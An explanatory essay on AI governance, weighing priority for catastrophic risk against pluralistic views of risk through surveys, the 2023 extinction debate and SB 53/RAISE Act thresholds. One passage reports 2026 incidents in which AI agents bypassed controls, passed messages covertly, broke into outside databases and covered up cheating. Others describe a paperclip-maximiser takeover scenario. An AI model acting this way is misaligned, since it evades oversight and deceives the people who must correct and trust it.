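# Whether AI governance can put catastrophic risk first and still respect different views of risk

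## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI governance is the set of laws, company policies, technical standards and international bodies people use to try to steer how artificial intelligence is built and used. Much of the debate within it is about which of AI's dangers should get rules, money and attention first. Some people would start with the worst outcomes, including human extinction. Others think those outcomes are very unlikely, or too speculative to plan for, and would start with the harm AI already does.

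Four people might bring different concerns about AI to a regulator with a fixed budget. A machine-learning researcher fears that companies will soon build systems nobody can control. A housing lawyer suspects bias in a screening program that keeps rejecting her clients for flats. A union official has watched a call centre replace half its staff with software. A doctor wants to use a diagnostic tool that has been under review for a year, and says the wait is leaving patients worse off. All four may be right. But if inspectors spend more time testing models for dangerous abilities, they have less time to examine the screening program, and the doctor would prefer fewer inspections altogether.

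Real institutions also have to trade some risks off against others because their resources and public attention are limited, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe the long dispute between "AI safety" (roughly the researcher's side) and "AI ethics" (roughly the lawyer's) as a struggle over scarce resources such as funding and public awareness.

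The director has to answer two questions. The first is how much priority to give catastrophe. She might hear the researcher before anyone else, reserve a third of the budget for his concerns, or refuse a licence to any product he can show is dangerous enough. These are all forms of catastrophic-risk priority, which means any rule that gives catastrophic outcomes more weight, earlier attention or stricter limits than other harms. The priority becomes domination of the agenda if catastrophe takes all or nearly all of the available money, attention and rules, leaving little or nothing for the concerns of the lawyer and the union official.

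The other question is how to weigh the views of people who see risk differently. Suppose the researcher puts the chance of an AI disaster this decade at one in ing ten, and the doctor puts it at one in a million. No experiment will settle the matter before the budget is due. Risk pluralism is the view that several different ways of judging risk are reasonable and that governance should give weight to more than one of them. A director who accepts it still needs a method, and her choice can determine how much priority catastrophe gets without her noticing. If she averages the two numbers, she gets about one in twenty, which is half the researcher's figure and fifty thousand times the doctor's. The researcher gets most of what he wanted, even though she gave both estimates equal weight.

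### Risk, severity and catastrophe

Some of the confusion comes from the word "risk", for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical meanings: an unwanted event that may or may not happen (lung cancer, for a smoker); the cause of that event (smoking); its probability; its probability multiplied by its severity; and the situation of having to choose when the probabilities are known. When the researcher says that the risk from AI is ten per cent, he means a probability. When the lawyer says that bias is the biggest risk from AI, she may mean the event she meets most often, or the one that does the most damage overall. They can therefore seem to disagree even when they agree on the facts.

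Probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely an event is. Severity is how bad the event would be if it happened, in whatever unit matters for the decision: deaths, money, damage to institutions. Expected harm is the product of the two:

expected harm = probability × severity

A factory with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills a million people has an expected harm of 100 deaths a year. So does a badly made car part that is certain to kill 100 people every year. Many people think it is a mistake to treat these risks as equal. Some consider the factory worse because a million deaths at once would also wreck a society, while others consider the car part worse because its deaths are certain and the accident may never happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the use of "risk" to mean expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its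 severity, to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. Some risk analysts now accept no other meaning, while several philosophers object that the technical definitions leave out things a risk assessment should cover.

The formula also needs a probability. People know probabilities exactly only in textbook cases such as fair dice and coins, though a machine part with a long record of failures comes close. Human extinction has no such record, so every figure for it is somebody's judgement. These figures still have some value, since engineers also have to estimate how often a brand-new component will fail, but two careful people can look at the same evidence and reach numbers a thousandfold apart.

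Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, though laws differ on where "very large" begins. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A virus that killed ten million people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity would survive. Official documents often combine the two. The World Internet Conference, for example, puts "Catastrophic and Existential Risks" in a single category, which it defines by consequences that are widespread and hard to reverse. Combining them obscures the common opinion that AI is likely to cause serious crises but unlikely to end civilisation. A GZERO Media columnist takes this view in *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t*, expecting crises from bioweapons and cyberattacks. The word "existential" can also cause confusion because researchers in AI ethics sometimes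 use it for a risk to the existence of a particular person or community, as Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in the glossary of *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*.

Governance also includes more than regulation. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) count principles, codes of conduct, standards, economic policy and the underlying research agendas as AI policy, along with legislation. So a company ranks risks when it decides which dangers to test for before releasing a model, whether or not the law requires it to, and a foundation does the same when it decides which laboratory to fund.

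### Three things "coexist" can mean

Putting catastrophic risk first and respecting different views of risk might be compatible logically, within one institution, or in politics. It is easy to prove that they are logically compatible and then write as if that showed they were compatible in politics.

Two ideas are logically consistent if both can be true at once. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, defend concern about extinction partly on this ground, complaining that critics seem to assume nobody can worry about two things at the same time. They are right that there is no contradiction, except in the extreme case where a rule says that the tiniest cut in the chance of catastrophe outranks any amount of other harm. Under that rule, the lawyer's concerns can affect a decision only when the options tie on catastrophe, and it would be odd to say that the rule gives her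 view weight. Less extreme rules can easily put catastrophe first and still give her view weight. The director never doubted that she could worry about four things, but she has trouble paying for them.

An arrangement is workable in one institution if the people there can run it with the staff, money and information they have. Bristow and colleagues suggest giving different concerns to different teams or departments, so that nobody has to win the argument about priorities. This helps, and many governments already divide work this way. But somebody still has to divide the budget between the teams, so the argument continues at a higher level. A problem that involves two teams may also be handled by neither. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn about this gap in what they call "compartmentalized coexistence", the version in which each group leaves the others to their own work, though they grant that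 it lets divided groups form broad coalitions.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also tried to measure how separate the two research fields are. They collected 3,555 papers and had a language model score nearly all of them on how far each one engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The model placed 95.4 per cent under "disengagement". Only 72 papers fell under compartmentalized coexistence, 59 under an attempt to bridge the fields and 32 under open confrontation. The disengagement figure probably overstates the hostility between the fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but any paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest score on their scale, and a paper about a fairness metric may have had no reason to mention it. The count does show that most work in the two fields is done separately, so a regulator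 who wants to combine their expertise will have to do much of that work herself.

A political arrangement is stable if enough people on each side keep preferring it to a fight, through elections, scandals and alarming headlines. To achieve this, Stix and Maas borrow an idea from constitutional law, the incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a policy without agreeing on why it is right. Their model cases include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For AI, a duty to report incidents looks like a good candidate. A researcher who wants to hear about systems that escaped their controls and a lawyer who wants a record of wrongful refusals could both support it without either persuading the other to share their concern. Most places lack such a duty. The World Internet Conference found reasonably settled arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses in fewer than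 30 per cent of the 24 countries it examined.

Such agreements work when one measure serves several purposes. They offer little when the director most needs help, such as when the last ten inspectors can go to the researcher or the lawyer but not both. Bristow and colleagues also worry that if the public comes to see only two camps, political parties will adopt one each and regulation will stall.

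### How the dispute became public

Stix and Maas (2021) described a divide between scholars of "near-term" and "long-term" AI problems, and feared that open quarrelling would lead policymakers to see the whole field as a set of interest groups. The dispute reached a mass audience in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures. Within days DAIR (2023), a research institute that Timnit Gebru founded, answered that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. In mid-May Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued that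 attention to imagined long-term risks does a disservice to the people AI affects today.

This complaint, the distraction claim, is that attention to AI catastrophe reduces attention to harms AI already causes. It was circulating before the document that people most often associate with it. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals signed it, Goudarzi (2023) reported, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also called it crucial to address the harm AI was already doing, but the signed statement did not include that point.

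Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent, though they did not deny that AI might one day kill everyone. They expected people misusing AI to do great damage long before any system acted on its own, and they objected that the executives who had signed stood to gain power from the rules they were asking for. They also argued that if existing systems or their immediate successors could wipe out humanity, the companies should shut down their data centres at once. If the danger instead depended on some unpredictable scientific advance, as they thought most signers believed, then harms that governments could reduce now should come first. They thought extreme risks should be part of the conversation but should not dominate it.

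The dilemma leaves out a position that many signers may well have held. A danger ten years away can still need work today if the work takes ten years. But the dilemma does show that the statement gave neither a date nor a probability, and "global priority" is hard to turn into a budget without them.

The defenders replied over the summer. Price and Connelly argued that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it, and that nobody had shown extinction from AI to be unlikely enough. Brauner and Chan (2023) were conciliatory in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, arguing that doomsday risks are real but are no reason to stop discussing present harms.

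International AI meetings in 2023 and 2024 concentrated on safety, but by the 2025 summit in Paris policymakers had moved away from existential risk. The think tank Brookings welcomed this shift for the time being because resources were shrinking. The dispute returned in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that a researcher had resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, and that a senior colleague there had put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over ten per cent. Marcus (2026) renewed an old complaint in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, writing that constant talk of the end of the world had made AI's real harms worse.

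### What AI systems can do in late 2026

AI has changed since the debates of 2023. The leading systems now work as agents, planning and carrying out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. The World Internet Conference notes that they are particularly good at finding weaknesses in computer code, and that they have carried out multi-step attacks on their own on test networks without active defenders. They also speed up AI research.

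The director's first visitor considers the events of summer 2026 evidence enough. In July, Anthropic disclosed that badly configured tests had let its models reach and affect outside systems. In August, OpenAI described a case in which a model had bypassed its controls and affected real infrastructure at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal, the agents in that case passed messages covertly, broke into outside databases and covered up their cheating. Its two writers, long-standing advocates of technological progress, see little sign that the agents acted of their own volition, but add that software can do terrible damage without volition.

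The doctor can point to the same abilities. A system that finds a hole in a hospital's software can help the hospital close it, and a rule that delays the system delays the repair. (President Trump's objection to slowing AI down is a cousin of this one: he fears losing the American lead to China.)

The lawyer and the union official can already point to evidence. An OECD monitor collects media reports of AI incidents and hazards, from deepfake fraud to disputes over automated decisions. It logged about 2,700 in 2024 and about 4,600 in 2025, and the 2026 count had passed the 2025 figure by the end of August. Some of that growth may only reflect more reporting. South Korea's central bank found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and that 268,000 of the lost jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. Employment among people in their fifties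 rose in the same industries. The bank could not say how much of the change was due to AI.

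## What people disagree about when they disagree about AI risk

The union official and the doctor could argue about the South Korean job figures for a long time before realising what they disagree about. They might disagree about how likely a harm is, if he thinks AI caused most of the losses and will cause more, while she thinks those jobs were going anyway. Even if they agreed on the cause, they might disagree about what counts as harm. He might think it bad for a young woman to lose work she was good at, even if she soon found another job at the same wage, while the doctor counts only lost income. They might also disagree about how much weight the worst cases deserve, if he worries most about the small chance that most office work vanishes within a few years and she plans for the most likely outcome. They might disagree about who should bear the risk and who should gain, if he objects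 that young people are losing work to software that makes their older colleagues more valuable. Finally, they might disagree about what evidence is admissible, if she refuses to conclude anything until somebody compares similar firms with and without AI, while he thinks the call-centre staff have already told him enough.

Most arguments about AI mix several of these, and people often use evidence about one to argue about another. Bristow and colleagues think that the "ethics" and "alignment" camps fundamentally disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control, and that many of their other disagreements, over urgency, money and good faith, follow from that. But they also describe a difference in values that would remain even if the two camps agreed on every probability. Alignment researchers mostly want to protect the greatest number of people, including people not yet born, while ethics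 researchers give priority to those who already carry most of society's burdens. So even if the researcher persuaded the lawyer that he is right about the odds, she might still not agree to give him her share of the budget.

Disagreements about evidence are the hardest to notice, because both sides may be looking at the same graph. AI developers have found that models improve predictably as they grow, a pattern known as scaling laws. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025), Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard argue that people interpret this pattern according to what they already think intelligence is. People who think of it as a single general capacity see progress towards superintelligence, while those who think of it as a collection of separate abilities see improvement on particular tests. Oldenburg and colleagues based this contrast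 on the research literature, not a survey of researchers, and they treat the two views as ends of a spectrum. The contrast matters less for some dangers than for others, since a program that can break into hospital computer systems is dangerous whether or not it has general intelligence.

### Publishing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has a copy of them can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. Once a laboratory has published the weights, it can never take them back.

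Suppose a laboratory wants to publish the weights of a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software, and asks two advisers, Marta and Daniel, whether it should. They agree that small hospitals would use the model to repair their systems, which would save 40 lives over the next five years, and that there is a 1 in 100 chance that criminals would use it for an attack that killed 2,000 people. They trust the same tests, count only deaths as harm in this case, and think 2,000 deaths are fifty times as bad as 40. Neither cares which hospitals gain and which lose.

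Marta would publish the model weights because the attack has an expected harm of 20 deaths and publication saves 40 people. Daniel accepts her arithmetic but thinks a decision-maker should count the worst outcome more heavily than its probability alone would justify. He multiplies the attack's expected harm by five, gets 100 against 40, and would keep the weights private. They agree on four of the five questions but give the laboratory opposite advice.

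More testing probably won't settle the disagreement. If new tests halved the estimated chance of an attack, Daniel would still refuse, since he needs it below 0.4 per cent. Marta would still publish even if the estimate rose by half, since she would change her mind only at 2 per cent. The advisers differ in their risk attitude, which is the weight each gives to the worse outcomes of a gamble. A later section covers the formal theory.

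Marta and Daniel could also disagree about fairness. Suppose Daniel multiplies just as Marta does, but the 40 people saved are patients of hospitals with their own security staff, and the 2,000 who might die are patients of poorer hospitals without any. He might object that the second group is being put at risk to make the first safer. His advice would be the same as before, but the laboratory might change his mind by giving the poorer hospitals the model six months early. That offer would not have answered his earlier objection unless it also made the attack much less likely.

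### Dread and ways of life

Research on how people perceive risk is much older than the debate about AI, and nuclear power prompted much of it. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described the "psychometric" approach, in which researchers ask people to rate dozens of hazards on many scales and look for ratings that rise and fall together. Slovic called one of the two main clusters of ratings "dread". People who rated a hazard as dreadful also tended to think it uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfair in whom it hurt. The other cluster combined ratings of whether a hazard was new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show its effects.

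Experts and laypeople used the word "risk" differently. Experts' ratings followed the number of deaths a hazard caused in a year. Laypeople could estimate those deaths tolerably well when asked, but their ratings depended more on dread and on the chance of disaster. In one comparison of thirty activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth. Many of the League members knew that nuclear power killed few people in an ordinary year, but they were worried about a year in which there was a disaster.

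An AI that escapes human control would presumably rate high on both clusters. Slovic's findings therefore give the director a reason to expect people to fear it more than other hazards with the same expected harm, but she can't tell from them whether that is a bias she should correct or a preference she should respect. The findings also explain less about why two neighbours fear different things than about why people in general fear one hazard more than another.

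In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Douglas and the political scientist Wildavsky argued that nobody can attend to every danger, so every society has to choose. One of their examples, cited in a New York Review of Books review of the book, was a people in Zaire who lived among many hazards and singled out barrenness, bronchitis and lightning. Douglas and Wildavsky thought people choose the dangers that help them defend the way of life they favour. Calling something dangerous gives a reason to restrict it and to blame whoever does it. Wildavsky restated the idea in an interview with Phillips, in *Aaron Wildavsky*, saying that people take or reject risks partly to support the social relations they like.

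The legal scholar Dan Kahan sets out the scheme behind this in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*. Ways of life differ in "group", which is how much people depend on one another, and in "grid", which is how much rank and role determine what each person may do. Individualists like commerce, so they tend to dismiss claims that industry is dangerous. People who favour hierarchy tend to dismiss these claims too, because they imply that those in charge are incompetent. Egalitarians with a strong sense of solidarity already see industry as a source of injustice and readily believe that it also pollutes rivers.

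The theory was hard to test with the first questionnaires, which scored each worldview separately. One person could score as both a firm egalitarian and a firm believer in hierarchy, and the theory made no prediction about what that person would fear. Kahan and his collaborators replaced these questionnaires with two sliding scales, one for group and one for grid, which give each person a single position.

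Cultural theory fits some of the AI dispute very well. It predicts that free-market technologists will dismiss the dangers and that critics of corporate power will believe in them. It fits the extinction statement of May 2023 badly, because industry leaders signed a warning about their own product. A defender of the theory could reply that the executives stood to gain power from the rules they asked for, an argument Lazar and colleagues made for other reasons. But if the theory can explain elites whether they deny a danger or announce it, it doesn't explain much about them.

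### Sunstein, Kahan and the test for an error

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein catalogued the mental habits and social pressures that lead people to overestimate dangers. He proposed giving more decisions to experts insulated from political pressure, who would weigh costs against benefits. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues called this the "irrational weigher" model, in which the public tries to weigh risks but does it badly. Kahan had described it in a 2005 blog post on Sunstein's "secret ambition" as a response to the "rational weigher" model, in which people weigh risks sensibly. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues proposed a "cultural evaluator" model instead, in which people's fears express their view of what a good society looks like. They argued that this better explains why individuals disagree about risk, why experts do too, and why the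 disputes are so bitter. If they are right, a panel of experts that overrules public fears also overrules the public's idea of a good society.

Sunstein replied that people who let their values distort their judgement of the facts are still making mistakes, and that a democratic government should respond to values but not to errors. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered that worldviews influence experts' assessments too, and that anyone committed to democracy cannot simply dismiss public perceptions as failures of reasoning.

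Sunstein has the stronger argument about probabilities. Suppose a man thinks an accident unlikely because he hates the regulations that would follow if it were likely. The government should consider his hatred of regulation as a value, but his estimate is still wrong, and deferring to both would count the same dislike twice. But Sunstein's remedy doesn't follow from this. An expert can tell Marta and Daniel the chance of an attack, but not how much extra weight to put on the worst case or whether patients of poor hospitals should carry the risk. Any cost-benefit analysis she gives them will contain an answer to both questions. Kahan and his co-authors suspected that the best defence of Sunstein's programme might be that a calculation that looks neutral keeps a divisive fight about values out of the law. That may help a director with four angry visitors, but only as long as none of them finds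 the value judgments in the appendix.

The director could check whether a disagreement comes from a factual error by asking each visitor to suppose the facts were different. The doctor opposes testing models for dangerous abilities because she puts the chance of an AI disaster at one in a million. If she would drop her objection at one in ten, she and the researcher disagree about a fact, at least one of them is badly wrong, and the director should find out what she can about the chance before spending anything. If the doctor would still oppose the tests, her estimate isn't the reason she opposes them, and correcting it won't change her position. Slovic's surveys did something similar by asking about deaths and about "risk" separately.

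The director could also check whether people apply their standards of evidence consistently. The lawyer may refuse to consider forecasts of extinction until she sees a documented case. That rule is defensible if she also applies it to forecasts of an AI monopoly, but it is probably a bias if she doesn't.

These checks have limits. People are bad at predicting what they would think if the world were different, and nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time to use the result. A view can also pass every check and still be unreasonable. Someone who knows all the facts and consistently gives no weight to harm abroad has made no factual error. But most people would want him to defend that view to people abroad before the director gave it any weight, which is a moral test rather than a psychological one.

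### Where the public arguments divide

In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) applied a version of the "suppose it were otherwise" test to recorded conversations. They used 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme with many guests from science and technology, from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, and the premises behind them. The models also filled in unstated premises, since 76 per cent of the arguments needed at least one. They then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments on the same topic, identified where they clashed, and checked whether each clash would disappear if the speakers settled another one. The clashes that would remain are the "root" disagreements.

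Koçak and colleagues compared the share of each type among root disagreements with its share among all the premises, which is roughly what one would expect if people clashed at random over whatever they talked about:

| Type of premise | Extinction: root disagreements | Extinction: all premises | Jobs: root disagreements | Jobs: all premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
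| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

On both topics, speakers disagreed much more about forecasts and causes than about current facts or values. The few remaining disagreements were about definitions. Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who thinks the fears are overblown, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and about whether anyone could recover from a failure.

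Other topics divided people differently. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI would eliminate jobs. They disagreed about whether the labour market would correct itself and about what society owes people who lose from a change that helps most others. On AI companions, Eugenia Kuyda, who built one, argued that they make people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute her measurements, but he doubted that comfort from a machine was the right thing to measure. About a third of the clashes on this topic were over values, compared with an expected quarter, though the sample was too small to rule out chance.

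Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found nothing invented, and had no reservations about 196. I don't think the result is quite as strong as that suggests, though, because of what the speakers were never asked.

LeCun and Yampolskiy can agree that extinction is unacceptable and still disagree about how many years of medical progress they would give up to make it slightly less likely. Marta and Daniel also agreed about how bad the attack would be. A podcast host who never asks his guests to weigh medical progress against extinction risk will not hear them disagree about it. Koçak and colleagues give two replies to a similar objection. They say that their method recovers unstated values, and that an earlier project, which brought opposing experts together for months, also traced their disagreement mainly to forecasts and causes. The second reply is stronger because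 the experts in that project could question each other. But they barely moved towards agreement, so a disagreement about facts can evidently last as long as one about values.

Values are much easier to find in manifestos. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three groups, looking at what future each text describes, who wins and loses, where technology fits into history and how much choice people have. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction, puts survival first and wants international limits on AI. The investor Marc Andreessen treats stagnation as the great danger and regulators as a cause of it. DAIR wants technology to be accountable to marginalised communities, and wants people to be free to refuse a harmful system even when engineers can build it. So these groups disagree about what counts as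 harm and who should bear it, as well as how likely it is.

Three texts can show that such views exist, but not how many people hold them, and Oldenburg and Papyshev chose these three partly because they read like manifestos. Oldenburg and Papyshev also criticize all three groups for believing that AI's course is already fixed. That criticism does not fit DAIR well, because by their own account DAIR's text presents AI as something people can reshape or reject.

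### What researchers and the public worry about

Most people take no part in the public argument about AI risk, and surveys give a rather different picture of their views. In an early comparison, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters about 18 risks, from biased algorithms to the collapse of civilisation. They asked separately how likely each risk was and how much damage it would do. Voters thought the risks more likely and more damaging than experts did, and were keener to slow AI down. But the two groups ranked the risks in a similar order, and both thought existential risks less likely than economic or ethical ones but far more damaging. The expert sample was thin, because few of the 8,000 experts the team emailed took part, even though each was offered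 $50.

Two people can agree that extinction is the least likely and most damaging risk on a list and still disagree completely about how much to spend on it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues therefore went too far when they thought their findings effectively dissolved the quarrel over near-term and long-term risks because both groups took the whole range seriously.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers. They did so in June and July 2024, and compared the 4,260 replies they analysed with 2023 surveys of the British public. Researchers and public chose the same three leading harms from a list: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed much more on benefits. Fewer than 1 per cent of the researchers thought AI could have no positive effect on people's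 lives, against 36 per cent of the public, and 9 per cent of the researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, against 28 per cent. Many people seem to share the experts' list of dangers but doubt that they will see any of the gains, and a regulator who assumed that the public was simply more frightened than the experts would miss this.

The comparison is rough, because the researchers came from 92 countries and the members of the public all came from one. Only about 5 per cent of the people O'Donovan and colleagues invited completed the survey, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. The answers also predate the agents and incidents of 2026.

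The finding that has drawn most attention is that only about 3 per cent of the researchers named existential risk when asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was named by 11 per cent and jobs by 7 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the prominence of extinction in public debate. It does show that few researchers put extinction first, but not that the other 97 per cent dismiss it. Most of the voters and experts in the 2024 survey would also have named something likelier, yet they rated existential risks among the most damaging. The figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. "Alignment and control", "advanced AI" and "disempowerment" were separate categories, and adding them brings the total to about 10 per cent at most, close to the share for malicious use.

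O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately avoided asking for a probability. They object to a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 researchers for the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, because they think such questions treat researchers as forecasters and hide how uncertain they are. The disagreement about admissible evidence also extends to how to find out what experts think. Asking researchers for their single greatest worry shows what they care about most, which a probability doesn't, but it leaves out how likely they think the other risks are.

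Beliefs about the future affected the answers. About half the researchers thought artificial general intelligence, a machine with broadly human-level abilities, was inevitable, though the survey left the term undefined. Only 5 per cent of them named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, but that compares with 1 per cent of those who thought it was not inevitable. The difference fits Koçak and colleagues' finding that forecasts divide people.

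## What counts as a catastrophe

Of the director's four visitors, the researcher is the most obviously worried about a catastrophe, but the union official might say that he is too. If software put half the country's office workers out of a job within two years, he would call it a catastrophe and expect the director to deal with it using whatever money she had set aside for catastrophes. She has to decide whether it counts as one, because any rule that puts catastrophe first needs a line between catastrophes and everything else.

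### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California set a legal threshold for catastrophe in SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes it as the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI, and as a milder successor to a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property loss or damage.

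Two further conditions narrow this a great deal. The harm has to come from "a single incident", and in that incident the model has to be doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
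- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. It also excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form without an AI model, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes New York's and California's definitions of catastrophic risk as identical, and the definition in the bill from the New York State Senate (2026) matches California's down to the exclusions. The earlier text from the New York State Senate defined a "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more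 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. New York lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50 to bring its law closer to California's, which is a good reason to change the number but has nothing to do with how bad the harm is.

The two definitions determine which risks a large developer must assess, write up and report to the state. They don't ban anything, unlike an acceptance threshold, above which an activity may not go ahead. A legislator can therefore choose a low figure because she wants companies to look for problems while they are still small, even if she doesn't think fifty deaths are comparable to the end of the world.

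*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of how experts rank AI risks, uses much higher thresholds. It counts a harm as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. Its threshold for deaths is 20,000 times California's, but its threshold for money is only 100 times as high. Dividing each dollar threshold by the number of people gives $20 million per person in California, $10 million in New York's earlier text and $100,000 in the study. Nobody meant these figures as prices, but anyone who writes a threshold in both lives and dollars has to choose a ratio between them, and these three differ by a factor of up to 200.

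From 2027, California will review some of its definitions every year, including which models and developers the law covers, but not the definition of "catastrophic risk". Leaving out the fifty-person threshold is reasonable, because advances in AI make computing thresholds outdated but don't make a death less serious. It is less reasonable to leave out the list of what the model has to be doing, which reflects what people feared from AI in 2025.

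### One accident, ten thousand mistakes and a lost democracy

Three imaginary cases show how much depends on the wording of the definition. In the first, an AI agent working without supervision attacks a power company in midwinter, causing a blackout in which 10,000 people die. In the second, a diagnostic program sends home patients who needed treatment, making one fatal mistake in each of 10,000 hospitals over five years. In the third, nobody dies, but officials hand more and more decisions to AI systems owned by a few firms and use the same systems to watch their opponents, until elections still take place but no longer change who holds power.

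| Definition | Blackout | Hospital mistakes | Lost democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Catastrophic | Not catastrophic | Not catastrophic |
| Saeri and colleagues' scale | One level below catastrophic | One level below catastrophic | Catastrophic if global or locked in |
| Human extinction | No | No | No |
| Existential risk | No | No | Only if the loss to humanity's prospects is drastic and permanent |

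The blackout meets the state definitions because the agent had no supervision. If a gang had directed the same attack at every step, it would have killed the same 10,000 people, but the model would have been acting under human oversight. The risk would then fall outside the definitions unless the model also escaped somebody's control. The risk that Marta and Daniel disagreed about, a 1 in 100 chance that criminals would use a published model to kill 2,000 people, might be excluded for the same reason, even though 2,000 deaths is forty times the number California requires.

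The hospital mistakes kill as many people as the blackout, but they fail the test because no single incident harms more than fifty. One reason for such a rule is that ten thousand casualties in one week can overwhelm the doctors who would have saved some of them. Another is that other laws already deal with bad medical software. But someone who only counts deaths has no reason to treat the two cases differently, and scattered deaths are easier to miss, which may be a reason to watch them more closely. California collects reports of some smaller events, since a developer must tell the state if it loses control of a model and anyone is hurt, but an ordinary misdiagnosis wouldn't qualify.

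Saeri and colleagues didn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so they would rate both the blackout and the hospital mistakes as "severe", a level that covers up to a million deaths. The same level includes an authoritarian takeover of one country. They reserved "catastrophic" for the collapse of democracy worldwide or for irreversible authoritarian rule. Under the state laws, the loss of democracy doesn't count because it injures nobody and damages no property, though the EU's broader category of systemic risk could more easily include it.

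Anyone choosing among these definitions has to decide whether it matters that deaths come all at once, whether losing self-government is as bad as losing lives, and whether a disaster has to be permanent to count as a catastrophe. These are questions about values, and the director answers them when she copies a definition from someone else's law.

### Kasirzadeh's slow route to collapse

Unlike the hospital deaths, which only add to a total, the small harms described in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) compound, because each one leaves society less able to cope with the next.

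She starts from the usual picture of AI catastrophe, a sudden, very large event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. She calls this decisive risk. The standard example is a superintelligent machine built to make paperclips. It takes over computers and factories to make more paperclips, and it removes people because they might switch it off. The damage comes from one source and spreads quickly because so much of modern life is connected to the machine. Nothing slows it down, since every computer it seizes makes it better at seizing others.

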